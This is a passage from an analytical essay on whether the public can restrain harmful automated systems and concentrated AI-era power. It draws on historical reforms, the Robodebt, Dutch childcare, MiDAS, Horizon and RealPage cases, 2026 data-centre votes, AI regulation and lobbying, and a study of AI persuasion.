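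Historians disagree about whether conscience or profit ended British slavery. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain abandoned slavery as it became less useful to British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it in 1807. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years. If they are even roughly right, profit alone can't explain why Britain acted against the trade.

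Moral opposition to slavery in the British Empire needed help from people with power. More than a million people signed petitions against slavery in 1833, when politicians were worried about unrest. The Reform Act of 1832 had abolished many of the small boroughs where planters and their friends bought seats in Parliament. Enslaved people also acted for themselves, and a revolt that began in Jamaica in December 1831 convinced many in London that slavery would become harder and bloodier to maintain.

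Parliament then paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending, and paid the enslaved nothing. Planters in several colonies soon brought in indentured workers from India, which weakened the bargaining position of the people they had owned.

Child workers in British factories also had self-interested allies. Adult spinners relied on children to keep the machines running, so they expected a limit on children's hours to shorten their own day too. Conscience probably mattered more in 1889, when Parliament first passed a general law against cruelty to children, since no industry stood to profit from it. But that law came 67 years after Parliament's 1822 law against cruelty to cattle.

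Animals can never vote, strike or organise, so their treatment is a good test of how far conscience alone protects those without power. Most rich countries punish people who torture dogs, but allow farms to keep enormous numbers of chickens in crowded sheds because better conditions would make meat and eggs more expensive. The law might similarly protect people with no leverage only from cruelty that benefits nobody.

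Old people have won state support even when their work was not needed. Britain's first state pensions, which Parliament approved in 1908, went to poor people over 70, most of them women who could not vote. But younger voters had reason to back the pensions, because they had parents to support and expected to grow old themselves. Workers could likewise back help for people who lose their jobs to AI, as long as they expect to be next. An elite that never expected to need such help would not have this reason to back it.

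### When the harmed have nothing to withhold

Sceptics ask whether anyone has ever checked concentrated power after the people it harmed had lost their economic leverage. The nearest case is Nazi Germany's murder of disabled people in institutions, which began in 1939. Nazi propaganda described them as a useless expense, and few of them could have organised any resistance. In August 1941, after many families had protested and a Catholic bishop, Clemens von Galen, had denounced the killings from the pulpit, Hitler stopped the gassing programme, which had killed about 70,000 people.

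The regime needed the cooperation of Catholics and of soldiers with disabled relatives to fight its war, but it didn't need the victims. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients less openly, by starvation and drugs, until 1945, so the protest changed the method of killing more than it saved lives.

Outsiders have sometimes restrained a powerful group on behalf of people who had nothing to withhold, but in each of these cases the outsiders had votes or money, or a regime needed their cooperation. There has been no case in which almost the whole population lacked leverage, because every ruler so far has needed more than a small fraction of the population.

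Rulers occasionally give up power without much pressure. Bhutan's king Jigme Singye Wangchuck planned a move to parliamentary democracy that many of his subjects didn't want, and the country held its first general election in 2008. He may have been thinking of his dynasty's survival, since the monarchy in neighbouring Nepal was collapsing. But the new democracy excluded the roughly 100,000 Nepali-speaking people his government had driven out or frightened away around 1990.

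Divisions within an elite are another possible check on its power. In one theory of the nineteenth-century reforms, parties gave the vote to new groups to win their support against rivals. That could still work in an automated economy, because a politician can need someone's vote without needing her work. But it works only while the losers of an election give up office. If a defeated government controls machines that can police a capital city, a majority isn't enough to remove it. The machines' operators must also refuse its orders, or the system must stop accepting them once the government has lost.

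## What happened when automated systems harmed people who could not leave

An automated system known as Robodebt produced false debts for Australians on welfare benefits. They made their government cancel or refund about A$1.8 billion of these debts and then pay them compensation, even though people on benefits can't threaten a strike and most governments could manage without their work. Robodebt and four similar cases are the closest direct evidence of how a society might respond to predatory AI, although most of them involved little AI.

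Only two of the five cases involved machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data. These were a Dutch model that chose benefit claims for checking and RealPage's rent-setting software in the United States. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, applied fixed rules, and the British Post Office's Horizon was ordinary accounting software.

### Robodebt in Australia

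From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used software to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The software took a person's yearly pay from tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no pay for 13 fortnights on benefits. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. If that much pay disqualified her from a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, she would get a bill for A$6,500 unless she could prove the software wrong.

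People who gave up benefits could still be pursued, because the department went back about five years and sought money from those who had since found jobs. It could take their tax refunds, and it deducted money from the payments of people who still lived on benefits. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, counts about 433,000 people with unlawful debts. About 381,000 of them paid a total of A$751 million, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Several people killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

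Government lawyers first warned in late 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging might conflict with the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. According to a royal commission overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 suspicious files a year by hand. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, and within months newspapers were publishing many stories about false debts.

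Ministers responded by attacking the people who complained. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry, but officials misled him about the legal advice. His April 2017 report found that the system followed the law, and ministers cited it against their critics for the next two years. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. The department corrected their debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions.

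In 2019 Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato took their cases to the Federal Court, where a ruling would be public. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero to try to end her case. It also asked the Solicitor-General for advice, and he concluded that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government then conceded Amato's case and stopped relying on averages alone.

The Australian government had refunded most of the money by the time a class action over its Robodebt scheme settled for a further A$112 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) approved the settlement, although about 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class got nothing from it. The judge saw little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. After a change of government in 2022, a royal commission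 found "dishonesty and collusion", and the victims' lawyers used its evidence to reopen the case. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million.

About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. The average share is about A$3,500 after a A$35 million fee for the company that funded the case. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who want their losses assessed individually will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

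Hardly anyone responsible has faced a penalty. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people it investigated had acted corruptly. The commission referred neither for prosecution, partly because criminal courts could not use what the two had admitted to investigators.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to account for it afterwards. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a family's childcare cost €10,000 and the state contributed €8,000, but the parents paid only €1,500 of their €2,000 share, the authority could reclaim the whole €8,000. The rule turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. From 2013 a machine-learning model helped to decide which claims staff would check. It was trained on claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect,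 and one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

Parents needed the benefit to pay for the childcare that let them work. Giving it up didn't cancel debts from earlier years, and the authority refused normal payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. About 69,500 parents had applied for compensation when applications closed at the end of 2023, according to the Dutch government, though not all turned out to be victims. Well over 1,000 children from affected families went into care, but it is unclear how many would have gone into care anyway.

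As in Australia, a government lawyer saw the problem early. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen of the tax authority advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her advice. The National Ombudsman published a critical report that August. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws then took up the story, as did two persistent members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten.

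The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party still came first in the March 2021 election.

The state offered every recognised victim at least €30,000, partly to pay people quickly. Even so, officials did not finish assessing the applications until the end of 2025, according to a later letter from the Dutch government. Officials first rejected some parents and later recognised them as victims, as described in written answers from the Dutch government (2026). The Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, gives late 2027 as the planned end of the whole operation.

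A flat payment inevitably gives some people more than they lost. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledges that by July 2026 members of parliament were asking about press reports of overpayment. Individual assessment would avoid overpayment, but Australia's timetable suggests that it can take a long time.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency spent $52 million on MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The system compared claims with employers' records. When the two differed, it could issue a fraud finding against a claimant without human review and add heavy fines. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly pay.

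Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Claimants had just lost their jobs and needed the money. Finding work again didn't protect them, because the state could seize part of their pay as well as their tax refunds. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 of the cases that MiDAS had decided without human involvement, it found no fraud in about 93 percent of them.

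Lawyers for claimants warned of the problem and sued in 2015. The agency stopped the automatic decisions within months, much sooner than Australia did, but the State of Michigan (2022) announced a settlement to compensate claimants only after seven years of litigation. A judge gave final approval in January 2024.

About 3,000 people shared the $20 million, and Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, says they would get back more than the state had wrongly taken. But they were a small fraction of the people MiDAS had accused. *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024) reports that the judge praised the lawyers for winning full repayment for everyone they could represent under limits set by the state's Supreme Court.

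Victims had to give notice of a claim within six months of losing their money, so someone whose tax refund the state seized in early 2014 would have missed the deadline before the first lawsuit. The state had refunded about $21 million in 2017 after reviewing old cases, so many people outside the settlement got their money back, but they generally got nothing for the harm of having gone without it.

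### Horizon at the British Post Office

The Post Office began installing the Horizon software in its branches in 1999. Errors in the software made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office required its subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, to pay the difference. It prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

Subpostmasters had often put their savings into their shops and lived above them. They could not switch to other software, and resigning would not cancel the alleged debts. WhyMedia reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions between 1999 and 2015. Many more people covered false shortfalls with their own money, and the main compensation scheme for them received 12,463 eligible claims, according to Asian Trader (2026). In 2025 the public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

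Subpostmasters complained almost from the start, and the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published their accounts in 2009. Independent investigators found faults in 2013, and the prosecutions had ended by 2015. A group of 555 subpostmasters then sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it.

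Four years later, courts had still quashed fewer than 100 convictions. In January 2024, millions of people watched *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about the case on the channel ITV. By the end of May, Parliament had passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

Compensation also sped up. The UK government had paid about £892 million by March 2025 (UK government, 2025). *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (UK government, 2026) gives a total of £1,666 million for more than 13,300 claimants, who received nearly half of the money in the 16 months after March 2025. Running the schemes has cost £126.1 million in legal fees, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (UK government, 2026).

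### RealPage and American rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. ProPublica reports that prosecutors alleged the software used private data from competing landlords, which let them compete less and charge more. Some features also limited rent cuts, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. RealPage and the landlords deny wrongdoing.

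Tenants can leave, but moving is expensive and the next building may use the same rent-setting software. In December 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing with such software cost renters about $70 a month per affected home, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. That implies about 4.5 million affected homes. Few tenants could have noticed, because they couldn't see what their rent would have been without the software.

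The first prominent warning was a ProPublica investigation published in October 2022. Renters' lawyers sued within days. Strupp (2026) counts about 50 large apartment owners and operators among the defendants in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The Justice Department sued in 2024 and reached a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. The settlement requires RealPage to stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents and to stop training its models on active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

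A court approved almost $360 million for renters in October 2026. The official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage itself among the companies paying. The fund covers seven years, but if the White House estimate is right, it comes to about $80 per affected home before legal fees, little more than one month's overcharge. States have won smaller sums, including $7 million from one landlord, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

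Observers disagree about whether RealPage has really changed its behaviour. Reed Smith, a law firm, stresses that the settlement requires the company to redesign features and accept a court-approved monitor. But *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, by the law firm Taft, tells landlords to carry on "mostly with business as usual". A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* (2025) thinks the settlement allows algorithmic price-fixing to continue. Landlords' lawyers and critics both expect little to change, which is a bad sign for renters.

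### Quick to stop, slow to repay

The table counts from the first prominent public warning, although insiders often knew earlier. For Horizon, "stopped" means the end of the prosecutions. For RealPage, it means the agreement with the Justice Department. RealPage's start date is the first day for which renters can claim.

| System | Harm began | Public warning | Stopped | Last payment | Years from warning to stop | Years from first harm to last payment |
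|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | 2016 | 2019 | 2028 or later | 3 | At least 13 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2005 | 2017 | 2019 | 2027 (planned) | 2 | 22 |
| MiDAS | 2013 | 2015 | 2015 | 2024 | Under 1 | 11 |
| Horizon | 1999 | 2009 | 2015 | Still paying in 2026 | 6 | At least 27 |
| RealPage | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 | 2027 or later | 3 | At least 9 |

The median time from warning to stop was three years for the automated systems and 56 years for the nineteenth-century abuses. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because winning the vote or ending serfdom meant changing a political order, while Michigan only had to turn off one function of its software. Truck, the payment of wages in goods, is a fairer comparison. It was illegal for the whole 56 years, but each miner had to sue his employer alone. The Australians could sue as a group of 648,000, with a law firm that charged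 nothing unless they won.

That advantage depends on the harm already being illegal. Australian law already tied benefits to actual earnings, and price-fixing has been a crime in the United States since 1890. Much of what the software does in the imaginary town may be legal, since a bank can usually charge more to people with irregular hours. The people harmed by legal practices would need a new law first, so their wait could be closer to the waits of the nineteenth century.

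The two systems that used machine learning did not take longer to stop than the others, but two cases are too few to support any conclusion. One reason to expect longer delays with machine learning is that its errors can be harder for the people affected to prove. Anyone with payslips and a calculator could show that a Robodebt bill was wrong, but tenants had no way to check a rent recommendation like this.

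### What broke the deadlock

Publicity alone seldom brought a remedy. Australian newspapers described Robodebt's main flaw in the summer of 2016 to 2017, but the scheme ran for almost three more years, until the government expected a public ruling against it. In the Netherlands, the press and parliament acted before the highest court did. In Britain, the High Court established the facts in 2019, but most victims got little until a television drama made ministers act. Each country seems to have needed at least two institutions to fix the problem, because the first to examine it either failed to recognize it or could not enforce a remedy.

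The Australian government that ran Robodebt stopped it and refunded the money before it was voted out, but it had no interest in an inquiry into its own conduct. The election mattered because its opponents set one up after they won. Without the evidence from that inquiry, the victims would probably not have won the second settlement.

Lawsuits also depended on outsiders willing to risk money. The judge in the first Robodebt settlement doubted that anyone could have brought the case if the law firm had not taken on the risk. In Tennessee in 1899, a dealer who had bought miners' store orders at a discount played a similar role. Such help is expensive, and costs consumed most of the Horizon claimants' settlement.

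These cases weaken the view that only people whose work is needed can win reform. Hardly any of the victims could have hurt the economy by refusing to work, but they lived among people who could still vote, sue and strike. The remedies were also cheap for those who paid. The A$475 million for Robodebt's victims is less than a thousandth of the Australian federal government's annual spending. Only RealPage, of the five, had its main business at stake, and it kept most of it.

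### What kept the systems running

In every public case, the victims had to prove their innocence. The Robodebt scheme asked people to explain earnings from up to five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Subpostmasters had to account for shortfalls without access to the records that would have shown the errors. English courts made this worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

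Besides a general faith in computers, officials had financial reasons to trust the software. Australia's government had announced savings of A$1.7 billion from a package that consisted mostly of Robodebt, so admitting the error would have created a budget shortfall. The imaginary town's council, which counts only the money it recovers, has a similar incentive.

Victims also had trouble finding each other, and voice, in Hirschman's sense, is weak when each person complains alone. The Post Office's helpline staff told some callers that nobody else was having problems. In Australia, officials left the compliance team's phone number off their letters so that people would have to reply online. Settling cases individually also kept victims apart, because each person who won had less reason to keep fighting and the next victim never heard about the outcome.

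Some of these obstacles are fairly easy to remove. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the algorithms. It also recommended publishing important tribunal decisions and suggested a body to audit automated systems. An audit could have exposed Robodebt quickly, but it would help less with a system like the town's, where no single decision looks wrong.

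### Harms that nobody put right

People eventually challenged all five systems successfully, which is evidence for course correction. But these systems are famous because somebody exposed them. If journalists and lawyers discovered only one harmful system in five, and governments fixed every one that was discovered, all the known systems would have been fixed while the victims of the other four-fifths got nothing.

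Capture, software that some Post Office branches used before Horizon, suggests that such hidden cases exist. It too produced false shortfalls in the 1990s, and the Post Office prosecuted some of its users. Yet it received little public attention until the Horizon drama prompted former users to come forward. The compensation scheme for its users opened only in October 2025 and had paid just over £8.5 million by July 2026, according to the UK government's *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Patricia Owen, who was convicted in 1998 after using Capture, died in 2003.

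The known cases also mostly involved large, sudden losses. People go to a lawyer over a false debt of A$7,000 or a theft charge, but usually not over an extra $70 a month in rent. RealPage is most like the town's software in this respect, and its victims recovered the smallest share of their estimated losses.

These systems all operated in democracies with independent courts and a free press. Xinjiang, in western China, shows what can happen without those protections. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, phones and other sources to pick out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined the platform's police app in 2019 and found mostly simple rules, such as flagging people who used too much electricity. According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017,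 and officials sent 15,683 of them to what they called "education and training". Residents could not easily leave, because the police had collected many of their passports.

This system served political control more than profit, so the government had less reason to regard the detentions as a mistake. China's government denied any abuse and said in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated". No Chinese court is known to have compensated anyone whom the platform flagged. Foreign journalists published the bulletin within about two and a half years, much sooner than anyone exposed Horizon, but no court or parliament in China was free to act on it.

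## Whether political reaction can keep pace with AI adoption

In each of the five cases of automated harm, the harmful practice ended within six years of the first prominent public warning. The software changed little in that time, so the complaints still applied when a court or minister dealt with them. By contrast, AI companies release new models several times a year, and their customers keep finding new uses for them. A reform that took six years might arrive after the imaginary town had dismissed everyone who could do the work without AI.

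### Cheap to change early, expensive to change late

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, buildings and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Cars are one of his examples. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought their most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

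The town council could face the same dilemma. Suppose its benefits software costs residents $4 million a year, so replacing it would save them $20 million over five years. Replacing it costs $2 million in the first year, and that cost doubles every year as experienced staff leave and the old records go out of date. Evidence of the harm also builds up, but more slowly.

| Year | Cost of replacement | Five-year savings | Savings the council can prove |
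|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $20 million | $0 |
| 2 | $4 million | $20 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $8 million | $20 million | $3 million |
| 4 | $16 million | $20 million | $6 million |
| 5 | $32 million | $20 million | $10 million |

Replacement would be worthwhile in any of the first four years, but the council could never prove it. If the town adopted the software twice as fast, so that the cost doubled every six months, replacement would be worthwhile for half as long.

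Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply after a mistake, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. If a working backup kept the replacement cost at $2 million, the council could justify the change in the third year.

Governments have sometimes restricted a technology after it was in wide use. Refrigerators and spray cans had used CFC gases for decades when chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, which was easier because chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes.

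The first half of the dilemma may also be weaker for AI, because the people who build it keep predicting harm. *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever* (Wooldridge, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman speculating that some job categories could be "totally, totally gone". But such warnings are mostly about mass unemployment or disaster, and would not help a councillor notice that the software wrongly refuses people who seldom appeal.

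### Protest before mass unemployment

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one of the votes. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres.

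Opposition extends well beyond the towns that hold such votes, whose residents are probably unusually angry. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area. According to Wooldridge, local people blocked or stalled 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025.

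The backlash also crosses party lines. Wooldridge writes that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing senator Josh Hawley often sound interchangeable on AI. In Texas, Democrats campaigned against data centres and won the governorship and a Senate seat. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a state tax break for data centres that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion.

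These results are limited evidence of opposition to predatory systems. Voters were angry about utility bills and pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Keeping a data centre out of Urbana, Ohio, does not change how a bank there prices loans, and the data centre's developer can build elsewhere. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) also notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaigns.

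Even so, the votes weaken two pessimistic arguments. AI companies need land, water and electricity as well as workers, so residents did not need to threaten a strike. A town can refuse a building permit even if nobody needs its labour, though this works only while local governments keep that power and companies have few other sites. The protest also came before mass unemployment, whereas the concentration-risk simulation assumes that people notice the danger only afterwards.

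### Laws against visible harms

Protest has produced fewer laws, especially in Washington. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill's list of forbidden traits would cover existing systems. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

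Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but President Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute commentary, Londono (2026) expects this to produce lighter AI rules than many members want. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the left-right alliance would have to win over many Republicans besides Hawley.

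Binding laws exist elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, since February 2025, and has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans since January 2026. Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people took effect in August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation.

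Rules closer to the town's problem have done worse. The AI Act's rules for software used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against algorithmic discrimination in decisions of this kind but had repealed it by July 2026, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). One likely reason is that it is harder to tell who has been harmed by an overpriced loan than by a fake nude.

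The Trump administration is also trying to stop states from regulating AI. The president warned them against it in December 2025, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that more states were regulating AI six months later. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can cancel a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

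Congress can override state laws, and some members of both parties want it to. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Supporters of a national rule reasonably argue that fifty sets of rules would be harder for a small company to follow than for a large one. But replacing strong state laws with a weak national one would undo corrections that voters had already won. Three years is also a long time in AI, and the Collingridge dilemma suggests that states would find it harder to act afterwards.

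### Enforcement has barely begun

Five days before Minnesota's ban took effect, Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court on free-speech grounds. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge refused to block the law, mainly because the company had waited almost three months after it passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ban is therefore in force, but xAI has appealed, so higher courts could still strike it down.

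The US Justice Department has filed in support of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudify ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). It had already asked another court to dismiss a lawsuit by the civil rights group NAACP over pollution from one of the company's data centres (Moon, 2026, *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*).

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The commission could send the subpoenas without waiting for a new law, although subpoenas only collect evidence and don't penalise anyone.

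A government that investigates two AI companies while defending a third may be enforcing the law selectively. This is only a suspicion, because the disputes involve different laws. But selective enforcement would be a kind of capture, and counting investigations would not reveal it.

The US government can act quickly on AI, but secrecy makes its testing of new models hard to judge. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early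 November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without the terms, outsiders can't tell whether officials are restraining the companies, protecting them or choosing favourites.

Congressional committees could investigate using subpoenas, which don't need the president's signature and so can't be vetoed. After the elections, Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

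### What the industry's money has bought

AI companies and investors spent heavily to avoid this result. The Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in donations from them to political groups before the 2026 elections, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the groups spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

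The donors disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that the money not be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic's chief executive also personally gave Public First $1 million.

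The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, as did most Republicans whom either network supported. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

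The networks' money may have bought something even though they lost close races. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency companies support candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards friendly politicians and makes the donors look powerful. Spending on candidates in safe seats may have bought AI companies some goodwill in the same way. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' influence came from politicians' fear of them, and that their defeats have reduced it.

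Spending on lobbyists has continued to rise. The table uses figures from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026), POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) and Issue One (2026).

| Who lobbied the federal government | Period | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First quarter | $0.36 million | $1.6 million | 4.4 times |
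| OpenAI | First quarter | $0.56 million | $1 million | 1.8 times |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Second quarter | About $1.6 million | $3.17 million | About 2 times |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Third quarter | About $4.7 million | $7.5 million | 1.6 times |
| Eleven large technology companies and their trade associations | First half | $38 million | $41.8 million | 1.1 times |

Some of this lobbying is for regulation. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The sums are tiny for companies worth close to $1 trillion, which could afford to spend a hundred times as much. Slower growth in lobbying is therefore weak evidence of how much influence they could buy if they felt seriously threatened.

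Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public raises the separate question of who could restrain the company from inside. Fortune's October 2026 report on the filing describes a trust that elects most of the board. It also describes a single share, held by the seven founders through a company, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything else. Anthropic's stated reason for the trust is to keep the company committed to benefiting humanity when that conflicts with profit. The arrangement would stop outside shareholders, such as pension funds, from forcing a change of policy. It isn't elite capture, because it doesn't give the company control of any public institution. It could protect the public from greedy investors or leave the public relying on the judgement of a few people, depending mostly on the trustees and founders.

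### Whether chatbots could talk people out of protesting

Election advertising is crude compared with a chatbot that millions of people consult every week. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or another person, and then rate it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

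AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21. Most of these effects faded. AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months.

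Hackenburg and colleagues worry that this ability to persuade could strengthen whoever can afford the best systems, or the companies that decide which positions their models will argue. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small campaigns against rich opponents. Residents fighting a data centre could use it, and so could the developer.

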